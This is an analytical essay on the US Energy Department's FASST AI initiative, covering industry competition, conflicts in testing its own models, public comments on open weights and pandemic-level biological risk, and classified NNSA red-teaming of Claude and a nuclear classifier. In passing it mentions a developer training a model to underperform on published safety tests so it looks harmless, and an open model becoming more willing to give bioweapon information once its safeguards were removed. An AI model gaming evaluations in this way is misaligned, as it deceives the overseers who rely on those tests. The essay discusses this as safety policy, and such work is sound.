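This argument has some merit. Stevens told the Senate that a developer may spend months training a model and then many more months refining it, evaluating it and improving its safety and alignment. People who have done that work know things that are hard to learn from published papers. But the department would have to build models close enough to the frontier for its lessons to apply to the models people were worried about, and supporters did not dwell on this condition.

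Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who had left one of the Energy Department's laboratories to work in the AI infrastructure industry, doubted that the department could or should take on this role. In November 2024 he published *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt, align, or...*, his personal response to the department's request for comments. He argued that industry was ahead in investment, scale and innovation, and that the department, which had once set the direction for supercomputing, was now trying to join an effort already under way.

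Lockwood's most concrete example was Llama 3.1, a language model with 405 billion parameters that Meta released in 2024. Meta trained it in 54 days on a machine that he estimated to be roughly as powerful as Frontier by the usual scientific measure. Training it on Frontier would have taken at least three to six months of uninterrupted use of the whole machine, and every other scientific project there would have had to wait. The department would only have reproduced a model Meta had already released. A trillion-parameter model would have taken at least twice as long.

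Buying more computers would not have restored the department's old position. Nvidia, which sells most of the specialised chips for AI, had recently disclosed that four customers accounted for almost half of its quarterly revenue. According to Lockwood, those customers were buying in volumes that the department's science and weapons computing programs could not match, so chipmakers would design for them first. The department was also slow. It asked for proposals for Frontier in 2018, and the machine did not enter the ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers until June 2022. Lockwood contrasted this with a large machine that the AI company xAI and Nvidia had taken from first rack to first computing job in less than three weeks. The Frontier interval includes design and procurement while the other covers only installation, but that difference probably does not explain the whole gap.

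Turk gave the department more credit. He told the Senate that companies had first developed critical components of today's AI hardware thanks to the department's exascale investments. Lockwood's counterexample was Summit, a supercomputer the department switched on in 2018. It contained new Nvidia circuits that later became indispensable for AI, but the launch announcement didn't mention them, and Lockwood concluded that Summit had no influence on their invention. Both men may be right about different components. But Lockwood's account matters more for FASST, because past help to chipmakers would not have given the department influence over chips sold mainly to other buyers.

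Lockwood also doubted that the AI companies had much reason to work with the department. Hewlett Packard Enterprise and AMD sell to organisations like the laboratories, so they are natural partners. OpenAI and Anthropic want to reach the public directly and, in his view, money was the least of their constraints. The letter backing FASST that Manchin submitted to the Senate in 2024 fits this pattern. According to the hearing record, the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research, Application* (2025), five companies signed it: AMD, Arm, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel and Micron. All five make or design computer hardware, and none was a leading developer of frontier models.

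Lockwood disclosed that he worked in the industry whose methods he was recommending, and some of his advice would have benefited companies that rent out computing power. But the strongest part of his objection, his figures on training time, doesn't depend on that interest.

### A different target

Supporters replied that FASST would not compete with ChatGPT. Fu told Axios that its models would work in "the language of biology or chemistry or physics" and would not necessarily be the kind that recommend travel destinations or help people write essays. They would address problems that companies had little reason to pay for. Stevens thought that researchers should use commercial AI wherever it was the best tool. The laboratories still needed their own models because they had thousands of times more scientific data than the largest existing models had learned from, had to know exactly what went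 into a model before trusting it with critical decisions, and did some classified work.

This is a convincing reason to build scientific models, but it weakens the claim that building them would teach the department about AI safety in general. Lockwood noticed that advocates of "foundation models for science" spoke of trillions of parameters but then cited successes with models of a few billion, which a laboratory could train in a couple of hours. Building models that small would teach the department little about chatbots.

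The department could have built models near the frontier, at enormous cost and behind companies that were already there, or it could have built smaller models for science and learned mostly about those. Supporters tended to claim the benefits of both. At the 2023 hearing, Stevens said that some people might call the goal an artificial general intelligence for science, "or perhaps a super-intelligence for science". Such a project would certainly have produced lessons about advanced AI, but it could also have been dangerous, and the chance to learn from it does not by itself justify the risk.

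A more modest version of the argument still holds. Meta published Llama 3.1's parameters, so a laboratory could run the model, examine its internal workings and retrain it without spending months creating it. Meta did not publish the training data, but to study how behaviour arises in training, the laboratories could have made medium-sized language models of their own and kept full records. They could then have checked whether the findings held in larger commercial models, if the companies gave them access. Researchers could learn a good deal this way, but the work would not have needed the "world's most powerful" scientific AI systems that the department promised in July 2024.

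Lockwood was the best-known critic of the department's ambition to build AI, but his objection also does little to weaken the case for testing. He thought the department had more experience than the AI industry in maintaining public trust in dual-use technologies such as nuclear fission, and he called safe and trustworthy AI "a key area of promise" for partnership. In separate notes on FASST, he wrote that AI governance seemed to be its "most compelling aspect".

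### The builder as judge

Stevens wrote in his testimony that the laboratories would be "a primary developer" of AI models for science and national security. Within a few sentences of that claim, he also described the department as "a trusted neutral party" that could assess the risks of other developers' models. The testimony does not discuss whether these roles conflict.

The claim of neutrality is plausible when the model belongs to a company, because the department doesn't sell chatbots and wouldn't lose customers if OpenAI's latest model passed a test. But the department had reasons to go easy on AI companies, since it wanted them as partners and would have needed their permission to test unreleased models. It also had a reason to be harsh. Stevens had justified the laboratories' own models partly by saying that critical work required more trust and reliability than commercial systems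 offered, so every flaw the laboratories found in a commercial model would have strengthened their case for money to build more of their own.

The conflict is clearest when the department tests a model it built. A laboratory that has spent years and hundreds of millions of dollars on a model will want to release it. Its staff may test the model honestly and still share the assumptions of the colleagues who built it, and the bill did nothing to prevent either problem.

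Turk praised the department's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, for its dual mission of guaranteeing American superiority in nuclear science and learning to control the risks. But Congress abolished the commission in 1974, after years of complaints that an agency could not promote nuclear power and regulate its safety at the same time. Safety regulation went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research went to an agency that Congress folded into the Energy Department in 1977. The comparison is imperfect because FASST would not have given the department regulatory powers over AI, but Congress's decision to separate the two missions Turk admired is still a warning about combining them in one agency.

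Stevens offered a partial answer when he suggested that the laboratories give their methods to regulators. Regulators would then decide what to do about a bad result, which would separate that decision from the measuring. This might have been enough for commercial models, but for the department's own models it would have helped only if another body did the measuring too.

The weapons laboratories could have suggested another remedy from their own experience. Los Alamos and Livermore have long competed and reviewed each other's warhead work, because too few scientists elsewhere have the right clearances. One laboratory could have tested another's AI models in the same way, although both would still have answered to the same Secretary. Neither Stevens nor Fu proposed this in testimony, and no senator at the 2023 hearing asked how the department would judge its own products.

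### Safety or the race

Much of the public case for FASST had little to do with whether AI is safe. Its supporters also argued that the United States would fall behind, and this competitive argument took up more room in most of their statements:

| Statement | On leadership and competition | On AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Turk, September 2023 | Lists "falling behind" other governments as the first of three reasons to rethink AI | Lists protection from unintended behaviour and misuse as the third; calls for red-teaming |
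| Stevens, September 2023 | Wants a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project so that the United States leads | Discusses risk assessment and safety research in several paragraphs |
| Granholm, July 2024 | Promises breakthroughs in energy technology and stronger national security | Not mentioned in her quoted statement |
| Manchin, July 2024 | Wants the country to act "before our adversaries do" | Uses the phrase "safe and responsible AI" |
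| Manchin, September 2024 | Opens with a chart of China's lead in research | Mentions testing language models and the AI risk program, mainly in one sentence |

Secretary Jennifer Granholm's remarks come from the U.S. Department of Energy's press release on the FASST roadmap, which mentions safety elsewhere. The amount of space given to safety is a crude measure of concern, and Manchin in particular took the danger more seriously than his prepared remarks suggest. At the 2023 hearing he compared AI with the early internet, which Congress had left largely alone in the 1990s, and said he did not want to repeat that. He asked the witnesses about guardrails and whether it was too late to add them. He still spent longer in his opening statement on China's spending, scientists and supercomputers than on the danger.

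The evidence about competition with China was weaker than the confident tone implied. Manchin's 2024 chart showed China with 37 percent of high-quality AI research papers and the United States with 13 percent, but he described these shares as a measure of capability. Paper counts understate what American companies can do because, as Lockwood observed, engineers in the AI industry gain more from shipping a useful feature than from publishing. In 2023 Manchin had compared China's expected AI investment of $26 billion a year with $3.3 billion from the US government, but this comparison left out the large sums that American companies were spending.

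Outside supporters used similar evidence. A statement in the Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* cites China's lead in 37 of 44 critical technologies and presents FASST as one of two proposals that could change the trajectory.

"Falling behind" also referred to two different problems, that the United States might fall behind China and that the government had fallen behind American industry. The second was true, as Lockwood showed, but it is evidence against the first, since the companies that had overtaken the laboratories were American. A government that lags its own companies has good reason to worry about whether it understands their products, and supporters could have emphasized this argument for assurance much more.

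Turk tried to join the safety and competition justifications by arguing that AI leadership would require systems trustworthy enough for medicine and aerospace. This works for reliability, because an airline won't buy an AI system that fails unpredictably, so better assurance would help American products succeed. It works less well for the dangers Manchin raised. A chatbot that explains how to make a pathogen may be reliable and sell well. If testers found such a problem in a model that was ahead of China's, safety would be a reason to hold it back and competition a reason to release it, and supporters never said which should take priority.

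## What outside respondents wanted from the safety work

The people debating FASST in Congress were mostly department officials, laboratory scientists and senators. On 12 September 2024, the day of the second Senate hearing, the department sought outside views by publishing a request for information, a notice agencies use to collect advice before designing a program. Universities, AI developers, data-centre companies, investors, civil society groups and others had until 11 November to submit answers of up to 15 pages.

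The Department of Energy (2024) asked 16 questions, two of them mainly about safety. Question 3(a) was about open-sourcing the department's scientific and energy models, which means publishing them for anyone to download and modify. The department asked how to weigh the benefits to scientists against research security and other national-security concerns. In question 3(c), it asked what should inform its "ongoing AI red-teaming and safety tests", particularly for CBRN risks. To attract respondents, the department's announcement of the notice, *Request for Information on Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology* (2024), promotes earlier partnerships on cancer drugs and battery materials. It doesn't mention red-teaming.

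The word "ongoing" was accurate. The Department of Energy's slide deck of 23 September, *DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2024), lists testing models for CBRN and cyber threats as work under Executive Order 14110, and covers FASST on a separate slide. Advice on red-teaming could therefore have been useful immediately, whatever Congress did with the bill, while advice on open release was mostly about large models that the department had not yet built.

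In December the department reopened the comment period until 17 February 2025. The Department of Energy's *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI for Science* (2024) attributes this to "overwhelming public interest" and several requests for more time. By the new deadline, Donald Trump had been back in office for four weeks and had revoked the executive order behind the testing.

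### Who answered

The department took comments by email and did not promise to publish them, so the public record consists of what respondents chose to post themselves. If interest really was overwhelming, the posted comments are a small sample. They are probably also skewed, since organisations with a cause to promote have the most reason to publish.

Two of the published responses answer question 3(c) directly. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, wrote *Comment on Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology (FASST) Initiative* (2024). Hanke, Hopkins and Cicero wrote *Response to DOE RFI on the Frontiers in AI for Science* (2024) for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which works on pandemics and biological weapons.

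Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, answered the question on open release and mentioned red-teaming in passing. Public Knowledge, which campaigns on technology and consumer rights, did the same in its *Public Comment on Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI* (2024). SIIA, the software trade association, wrote two sentences supporting the plan to build scientific models, but both it and Lockwood skipped the two safety questions.

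None of the leading AI developers appears to have published a response, so the public discussion of how to test AI models did not include the people who had tested the most of them. Lockwood suggested one possible reason. He thought that people in industry who understood both AI and the department's computing would usually choose commercial work, such as making the next large training cluster more reliable, over answering a government request like this one. Companies may also have preferred to talk to the department in private, as some were already doing with the NNSA.

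Academic computer scientists are also missing. *CCC Responds to RFI on DOE's Responsibilities* (Griffin, 2024) announced a submission from the Computing Community Consortium, which promotes computing research, but the submission answered the department's earlier request on electricity and climate.

### Open models and the pathogen exception

Mozilla and Public Knowledge wanted the department to publish model weights as a rule. Weights are a model's learned parameters, and a developer has to publish them to open-source the model. The Johns Hopkins respondents wanted the department to withhold a small class of biological models.

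Mozilla proposed that everything FASST produced should be "public by default", including datasets, models, tools and, if possible, training data. It argued that openness would make AI safer, as it does software. Many people can inspect an open program, so somebody is likely to notice a flaw, whereas a company that keeps its code secret has only its own staff to find problems. Mozilla expected openness to help people find both security holes in AI and faults such as discriminatory answers.

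Public Knowledge based its case for open models more on accountability. Researchers, civil society groups and independent experts can check an open model themselves instead of trusting its developer. This argument applies particularly well to a public agency, since taxpayers would have paid for the model and the department would otherwise be the only judge of its own work.

Mozilla's direct answer to question 3(a), however, was mainly economic. It conceded that rapid spread is a "double edged sword" but argued that it favours the United States, whose entrepreneurs are quick to use new technology. It also argued that open American models would spread American standards, because many poorer countries can only afford free AI. That may well be right, but the department had asked how to deal with national-security concerns as well as how to value openness. Mozilla pointed out that closed models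 carry risks too, but did not propose a way to identify open models too dangerous to publish.

The Johns Hopkins submission is mostly about how to identify a model that poses a "pandemic-level" risk. Hanke and colleagues define this as a model that could make it much easier to bring back dangerous viruses that are extinct or survive only in laboratories, or that could substantially help someone create new pathogens able to start a pandemic. They counted pandemics among animals and plants as well as people. They worked backwards from these outcomes, asking which abilities would let a model contribute to them and then what data would teach it those abilities.

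The resulting category of "highly sensitive biological data" is fairly narrow. To qualify, a dataset must concern a pathogen that has pandemic potential or could plausibly be modified to have it. It must also contain certain kinds of information, such as what makes the pathogen spread between hosts, how it escapes immunity or medical treatment, or how to evade DNA suppliers' screening. Researchers with a legitimate need could apply for access. All other biological data would stay open, as has long been the custom in the field.

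Hanke and colleagues proposed that the department bar anyone from using its resources to build a model likely to create a pandemic-level risk, unless a formal review found that the benefits outweighed the risk. The department should keep any approved model off the internet and guard it against hackers and dishonest insiders. They also wanted to withhold any model that would be harmless as released but that someone could make dangerous by retraining it. Their example was Llama 2, an earlier open model from Meta. One version was significantly more likely to give out information on biological weapons after someone removed its safeguards.

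This example shows a weakness in the comparison with software. When a volunteer finds a security hole in a browser, the developer releases a fix and most users install it, but the developer can't fix a copy of a model that a hostile user has already downloaded. The volunteer may also have found an ability rather than a fault, such as a biological model's skill at predicting which mutations help a virus spread, and more inspection will only confirm that the model has it.

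Supporters of openness can reasonably reply that a few officials who restrict a model in secret can also make mistakes, and will face pressure to restrict more than they need to. The list of sensitive data could also grow over time, and the Johns Hopkins proposal describes it as incomplete. The proposal's best protection against this is its openly stated criteria. A scientist whose dataset the department withheld could argue that it doesn't meet them.

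The two sides would have agreed on most of FASST. A model for battery materials or fusion plasma is far from meeting the Johns Hopkins criteria, and Mozilla asked only for open access to unclassified data. Public Knowledge accepted that some uses of AI warrant limits on access, without saying which. The conflict is over biology, one of the three sciences whose "languages" the department wanted its models to learn. An exception to open access seems justified there because the harm could be enormous.

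The Center for AI Policy wanted the department to use test results to decide which parts of a model to make available and how strictly to check users' identities, under what banks call "know your customer" rules. A model that did badly might be available only to verified researchers, while one that did well might be free for anyone to download. This is more flexible than deciding by subject, since two biological models can differ greatly in what they can do. But if the tests miss a dangerous ability, the department could publish the model's weights before finding out. The testers would also have to retrain the model on sensitive data, because an attacker could do so after release.

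SIIA offered a technical compromise, which it presented as advice on data. Models retain traces of their training data, and an attacker can sometimes reconstruct that data from a finished model. SIIA recommended privacy-enhancing technologies, which protect data while a computer is using it. They can let laboratories train a model on each other's data without pooling it, or let an outsider use an encrypted model without seeing inside it. SIIA represents companies that sell software, so its enthusiasm is unsurprising, but the idea would let more researchers use a sensitive model than a ban on sharing would. It would not stop an approved user from asking the model for something dangerous.

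### Pandemics first, or accidents too

The department's question already emphasised CBRN risks, and Hanke and colleagues would have narrowed the list further by giving priority to anything that could cause a pandemic. They said that few people have the knowledge to judge whether a model's biological output is dangerous, and that working with these experts takes a lot of resources. If the experts' time is scarce, it makes sense for them to start with the failures that could kill the most people.

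They also explained why one kind of test would not be enough. The main worry with a chatbot is that it gives amateurs knowledge that experts already have, which testers can measure in a controlled trial. Specialised biological models, which learn from data such as genetic and protein sequences, could instead give experts a design that nobody had before. Testers would have no existing answer to check such a design against, and making the organism to see whether it works would be reckless.

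For those cases Hanke and colleagues proposed "safe proxy evaluations". A laboratory would test the model's designs on a harmless microbe to find out whether the model can make pathogens more transmissible. They opposed any laboratory test of a new model's ability to produce a real pandemic pathogen. Success or failure with a harmless microbe may not carry over to a dangerous one. A proxy test can show that a model deserves suspicion, but it is weaker evidence that a model is safe.

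The Center for AI Policy asked the department to test for technical risks, which arise without anyone meaning harm, as well as for misuse. A program that tests only whether a model could help terrorists would miss a model that does something dangerous while a well-meaning scientist is using it. The AI risk program in the Senate bill covered both kinds of risk, but the department gave only CBRN as an example in its question.

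FASST itself was a good reason to take technical risks seriously. The Department of Energy's slides described plans to connect its models to autonomous laboratories, where robots would run experiments chosen by AI and produce data for training more capable models. A mistake in such a laboratory could have physical consequences before anyone noticed it. Even the Johns Hopkins respondents, who were mainly worried about misuse, asked testers to consider what a model could do when combined with automated laboratories and other AI models.

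The request to test models in combination is sensible but would take a lot of work. Two models that are harmless alone might be dangerous together, for example if one designs a protein and the other explains how to make it. Twenty models make 190 possible pairs, not counting groups of three or combinations that include robots. Testers would have to pick the combinations that seem most worrying, which also takes expert time.

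Putting pandemics first is probably right for the most elaborate tests, but it doesn't justify ignoring accidents, since engineers can test for many of those without a security clearance or a biology degree. Hanke and colleagues said their method would also work for chemical, radiological and nuclear risks. But outsiders had little to teach the department about nuclear weapons, so it is fitting that the most detailed public advice it received was about biology.

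In October 2024 the US AI Safety Institute also asked for advice on safety tests, in its case for chemical and biological models. The Center for AI Policy's reply, *Comment on Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024), argues that these models are inherently dual-use because the knowledge that helps to develop vaccines can also help to engineer weapons. The two agencies asked about very similar tests a month apart, which supports the worry that the bill would have duplicated the institute's work. The Center for AI Policy's solution was for the department to work with the institute and the testing organisation METR to adapt safety tests to the department's needs.

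### Who may see the tests

No published response argued that the government should test alone. Respondents disagreed over how many outsiders should take part and how much they should learn.

Mozilla wanted as many people as possible involved in the safety work. It asked the department to include academics and civil society groups in red-teaming, to get the open-source community's help in finding threats, and to meet with outside partners twice a year. Mozilla had some relevant experience from running a "bug bounty" program, which rewards people for reporting flaws in AI models. Such programs attract patient people with unusual skills. They are useful in red-teaming because an attacker needs only one method that works, and they will think of more methods than a government team working from a checklist.

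Hanke and colleagues warned that a biological evaluation can turn into a "misuse roadmap". A model's answers may be dangerous, and the prompts that produced them may also work on other models. A published list of test questions would collect many hazardous topics in one place, and a developer could train a model to do badly on those questions so that it appears harmless. They worried that even a short summary reporting that a certain model gives useful information on biological weapons might attract people who want that information.

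Most of this is convincing, and Mozilla's general argument for openness doesn't address it. The summaries are the problem, because if the department can't even say that a model failed, outsiders can't tell a justified restriction from a mistake or an excuse. It could publish its general criteria and how many models it tested and restricted without identifying a dangerous one. Public Knowledge supported FASST partly because it would give the government the expertise to validate AI models independently of industry, but that would not help outsiders check the department's own models.

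Hanke and colleagues at Johns Hopkins proposed a permanent forum, hosted by the government, in which officials, companies, academics and civil society groups would exchange information about biological risks, some of it secret. Selected company staff would apply for security clearances. The idea grew out of a meeting of 51 people from these groups that the Johns Hopkins centre held in November 2023. Company representatives there said they were ready to cooperate but needed the government to tell them which risks mattered most and how to measure them. Hanke and colleagues thought that developers, who understood their models, and life scientists, who understood pandemics, each lacked the other's knowledge.

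SIIA preferred a few small advisory councils, each with members from industry, academia and civil society. It cited the AI Safety Institute's consortium as a source of lessons about convening many organisations. It also recommended trade associations, including itself, as members because each represents many companies. A small council can move quickly and is easier to trust with sensitive material, but it would exclude most of the people Mozilla wanted to bring in.

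A large crowd of volunteers is good at finding ways around a chatbot's safeguards and at spotting bias or ordinary security flaws, but a small group of vetted specialists should handle the questions about pathogens. There is a separate dispute over how much of the specialists' work needs a classified facility.

### Before release or after

People arguing about when to test models often confuse two kinds of release. If a developer keeps a model on its own computers and offers access over the internet, testing after release is a real safeguard, because the developer can monitor the model's use and shut off access when something goes wrong. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can do neither, so further testing is mostly a way to learn for the next release.

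Hanke and colleagues wanted the department to finish its tests before releasing anything, and proposed four steps. First, the department would define hazardous capabilities with help from scientists and policy experts, who would also watch for new ones. Second, it would set numerical risk thresholds. Third, it would run the evaluations, using methods that other testers could repeat. Fourth, it would apply the safeguards already assigned to whichever threshold the model had crossed. These include removing dangerous knowledge from the finished model, restricting who can use it, and stopping development altogether.

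The order matters more than the individual steps, because a team that has spent a year on a model will be tempted to accept an alarming score, and this is harder if someone wrote down beforehand what score would be alarming. The Johns Hopkins proposal was much stricter than the Senate bill, which set no thresholds and did not make release depend on test results. AI companies had already tried the approach, and Hanke and colleagues cited Anthropic's policy of attaching stricter safeguards to models as they become more capable.

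However, they did not supply numerical thresholds. Their definition of a pandemic-level risk depends on words like "greatly" and "substantially", which the department would have had to turn into scores. It would restrict useful models for vaccine research if it set a threshold too low, and approve dangerous models if it set one too high. Setting the thresholds is the hardest part of the plan, and probably no one could do it in a 15-page letter.

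The best argument for relying on tests after release is that users do things no tester imagined. An outside researcher may also need months with a model to find a subtle failure, and no agency will delay every release that long. Public Knowledge recommended red-teaming and rigorous safety testing together with "phased release", in which a few users get the model first and access widens if nothing goes wrong. This has the advantages of testing both before and after release, but only if publishing the weights is the final phase, because access can't be limited after that.

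Lockwood, by contrast, urged the department to hand out time on its supercomputers faster and accept that less oversight would mean more failures. By failures he meant wasted computing time, which is an acceptable tradeoff for speed when the project is a battery model. But for the few models that meet the Johns Hopkins criteria, the review before training is the most important one, because anyone who steals a dangerous model can skip every later test. To follow both pieces of advice, the department would need to sort projects by risk at the start and let most of them through quickly.

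### What the department did with the comments

The department does not appear to have published the comments, a summary of them or any account of what it changed because of them. It had not promised to do so, saying in its notice only that it might use the information to shape future programs and talk further with respondents.

The department asked for outside advice again in November 2025, this time on partnerships to build scientific models (Department of Energy, 2025). In January 2026 it asked for advice on training workers for the Genesis Mission, the AI-for-science program it had launched in November 2025. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Request for Information (RFI)* (2026), which staff prepared with AI tools, summarises more than 270 responses, over 1,100 pages in all, and names the organisations behind particular ideas. A similar document on FASST would have shown whether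 companies and security researchers answered the question on red-teaming, and what they wanted.

Some of what respondents asked for appears in the department's later work, but this is weak evidence that the department acted on their advice. The department's page at the old FASST address mentions privacy-enhancing technologies, which SIIA had recommended, and testing against CBRN threats. Both were already on the department's slides in September 2024, seven weeks before the first deadline for responses.

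The department has moved towards the position of Mozilla and Public Knowledge on open release. On 7 August 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced a series of open-weight models for science, starting with Genesis-Science-1, which it is developing with the American company Arcee. The department wants researchers to adapt these models to fields including energy, fusion and biology. The announcement cites open science, reproducibility and responsible AI as principles, but does not credit the 2024 comments.

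Outsiders can contribute training data, software and evaluations, and help review how the models behave, so the program also has some of the outside participation that Mozilla wanted. According to the project's website (Department of Energy, 2026), each contribution must pass five "gates": scientific fit, rights and handling, expert and evaluation readiness, technical integration, and final selection. Reviewers might stop a hazardous dataset at the second gate, but none of the five explicitly checks for misuse. The gates also apply only to contributions, not to the finished model.

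The department may well test Genesis-Science-1 for dangerous abilities before it publishes the weights. But neither the announcement nor the website sets a threshold that would stop publication or makes an exception for the kind of biological models Hanke and colleagues described. This hardly matters for a physics model, but for biology, the department has committed to open weights without publicly answering the strongest objection it received.

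## Whether AI testing needs classified facilities

The Johns Hopkins respondents wanted vetted specialists to handle the most dangerous biological questions. Testing a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons also requires security clearances and a network cut off from the public internet. The Energy Department already had both, which was one of the better reasons for giving it the job. But outsiders cannot check tests they are not allowed to see, and most of the risks in the Senate bill have little to do with nuclear secrets.

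### Computers, data platforms and testbeds

As part of the computing pillar, both versions of the U.S. Senate bill would have required the Secretary to support new supercomputers and AI platforms, classified and unclassified, in facilities the department owns. The bill lists evaluation as one use for the computing power the Secretary was to buy, along with developing, training and deploying models, but it reserves no share for testers. Testers who wanted time on a classified machine would have had to compete with model builders and probably with the weapons program.

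The clause on safety research adds "unclassified and classified data platforms across the Department". The bill does not define a data platform, but the term usually means a shared system for storing and analysing data. A classified one could have held test questions, the models' answers and the experts' grades. Scientists at Livermore could then have checked the grades given at Los Alamos. The classified platforms are the only secure facilities that the bill ties directly to research on AI risk.

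Neither the July text of the bill nor the committee's version requires any testbed to be classified. The bill defines testbeds broadly enough to include a new chip on a bench, a simulated power grid or a chatbot tested in a locked room. The July text called for "early-stage" testbeds, and the committee added "application-stage" ones. That was a useful change because a model can do well in a demonstration and fail once engineers connect it to real equipment. Both versions list testbeds for AI in "cyberphysical systems", meaning computers that control machinery.

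The bill also required the Secretary to use the department's screening tools to make sure that the computing and other resources it bought came from trusted suppliers. This precaution is sensible because someone who tampered with a chip before it reached a classified network could steal data or change results. But it applies to purchases, and it is unclear whether borrowing a model from a company for testing would count as one. The bill did not require testers to confirm that the model they received was the one the company offered to the public.

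Neither version names a dedicated secure building for AI testing. The committee substitute directs the Secretary to consider using existing public and private resources where practicable. The department already had classified computers for maintaining the nuclear stockpile, which the bill's findings mention, so AI testing would most likely have run on existing secure networks. The Department of Energy now says it is building testbeds where developers can safely try new tools, hardware and algorithms. These sound more like a service for developers than a closed facility for judging their models.

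### Why a grade can be a secret

A grade on a chatbot's answer about how a nuclear weapon works can be more sensitive than the answer itself. The answer may draw entirely on public sources, which contain mistakes and contradict one another. A physicist without a clearance can say whether the answer sounds plausible, while a weapons designer knows whether it is right. But the designer can't say so in public, because confirming the answer would tell everyone which public account to believe, and rejecting it would rule one out.

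The questions need protection for a similar reason. A good set would focus on what is difficult for a weapons program, so it could reveal those difficulties to a reader. If testers typed their questions into a public chatbot, copies would end up on the company's servers. The answers may need protection, since the Atomic Energy Act's restrictions can apply to them too.

Some test results are more sensitive than others. A statement that testers examined six models last year reveals almost nothing about weapons, while a table showing which model did best on each topic would help someone choose a model to misuse. Officials have to decide how much detail between these extremes is safe to release, and they have more reason to fear disclosing too much than too little.

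The company supplies a copy of its model, which runs on a secure network. Government experts keep the questions, put them to the model and grade the answers. The company receives a summary that people without clearances can read. The company also needs to protect the model's weights, which are among its most valuable property and which a thief could run without any safeguards. Senator Barrasso's doubts about security at the laboratories should therefore concern AI companies as much as they concerned him.

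This arrangement protects both sides but makes faults harder to fix. A developer normally fixes a fault by reading the conversation in which it occurred. Here the developer may learn that a model gave worrying answers in some broad area but not see the answers.

### Claude on a top-secret network

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has described an arrangement of this kind with the NNSA. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (November 2024) was an early public account. NNSA experts had been red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet since April to see whether people could misuse it for purposes such as developing weapons. They then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot program due to run until February 2025. Anthropic used its partnership with Amazon Web Services, a cloud computing company, to prepare Claude for government use. It believed that nobody had used a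 frontier model in a top-secret environment before.

Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA counterterrorism and counterproliferation official, told Axios that the agency's expertise was "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation". Marina Favaro, Anthropic's national security policy lead, agreed that the government had expertise that companies lacked. Neither disclosed what the testers found. Anthropic said it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests.

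All of this happened without FASST, since the red-teaming began before the department announced the initiative and Congress never passed the bill. In October 2024, President Biden issued a national security memorandum calling on the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI safety in classified settings. The government could evidently arrange a classified test with its existing laboratories, a willing company and a cloud provider.

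The timing was less impressive, since Anthropic had released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and the NNSA's pilot still had months left in November. Later findings could improve the safeguards or a future model, but the public already had this one. Classified testing may always struggle to keep up with a company that releases several models a year, because staff must move each new model onto the secure network and a small group of cleared experts must find time to test it.

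Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, is the company's public account of how it tested the models. Anthropic ran no nuclear or radiological evaluations of its own and relied on a formal partnership with the NNSA that dated from February 2024, two months before the red-teaming began. The NNSA gave the company only "high-level metrics and guidance". Anthropic reported that the tests influenced the safeguards, but did not publish the results for either model.

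By contrast, the biology chapter of the same document describes a trial in which Anthropic asked small groups of people to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with Claude and some with only basic internet resources. Graders gave the group using Claude Opus 4 an average of 63 percent and the group without Claude 25 percent, a ratio of about 2.5. The company's analysis had put the limit of acceptable risk at a ratio of 2.8 and significant additional risk at 5. Anthropic decided that the result was too close to the limit to rule out the need for stricter safeguards.

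Readers can raise useful objections to this only because Anthropic published the design, the scores and the thresholds, while withholding the dangerous answers. They can object that the groups had only eight to ten members, that the margins of error were 13 points either way, and that having a written plan is far from having a weapon. They can also ask why the company picked 2.8. The nuclear part of the document gives critics no comparable information.

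### A nuclear classifier

The NNSA's work with Anthropic produced a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, which outsiders can examine at least in part. The classifier, which the company announced in August 2025, looks for conversations with Claude that may be about developing nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains how the two sides built it without handing over their secrets.

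After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation from a harmless one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Officials had prepared the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to use it, and the company turned it into a classifier. Anthropic didn't want to share its users' conversations with the government to test the classifier, and the NNSA couldn't share classified ones. Instead, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts from NNSA examples, ran them through the classifier, and sent the results to the NNSA to check. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300.

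In this test, according to Anthropic, the classifier detected 94.8 percent of the prompts about nuclear weapons, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2 percent of all the prompts correctly. These are good results, but they are limited evidence of how well the classifier would work in real use. If there were no false alarms, every error was a missed detection, and the percentages then imply that nearly three quarters of the test prompts were ones the classifier should have detected. Such prompts are presumably very rare among real users.

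That matters most for the false alarms. If Anthropic used about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless conversations would make no mistakes on 80 of them nearly half the time. If that were the true rate and one nuclear conversation in a thousand were really worrying, the classifier would raise about ten false alarms for every real case it caught. This example is hypothetical, but it shows why a test on a few hundred artificial prompts can't establish how often the classifier's alarms will be correct.

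Anthropic ran the classifier on some of Claude's traffic, and it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classed them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who hadn't known it was running. Anthropic concluded that the classifier was working well in practice, but published no error rates for real traffic.

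The classifier is still the best public evidence that classified testing can lead to a practical safeguard. The NNSA turned secret knowledge into a list that uncleared engineers could use, and Anthropic offered to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The evidence does not show that Claude was dangerous before the classifier was added, or that any particular NNSA test result led to the classifier.

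AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan* reports that Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, called Anthropic's promise "security theater". Khlaaf has a background in nuclear safety, and the institute is often critical of the AI industry. She argued that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

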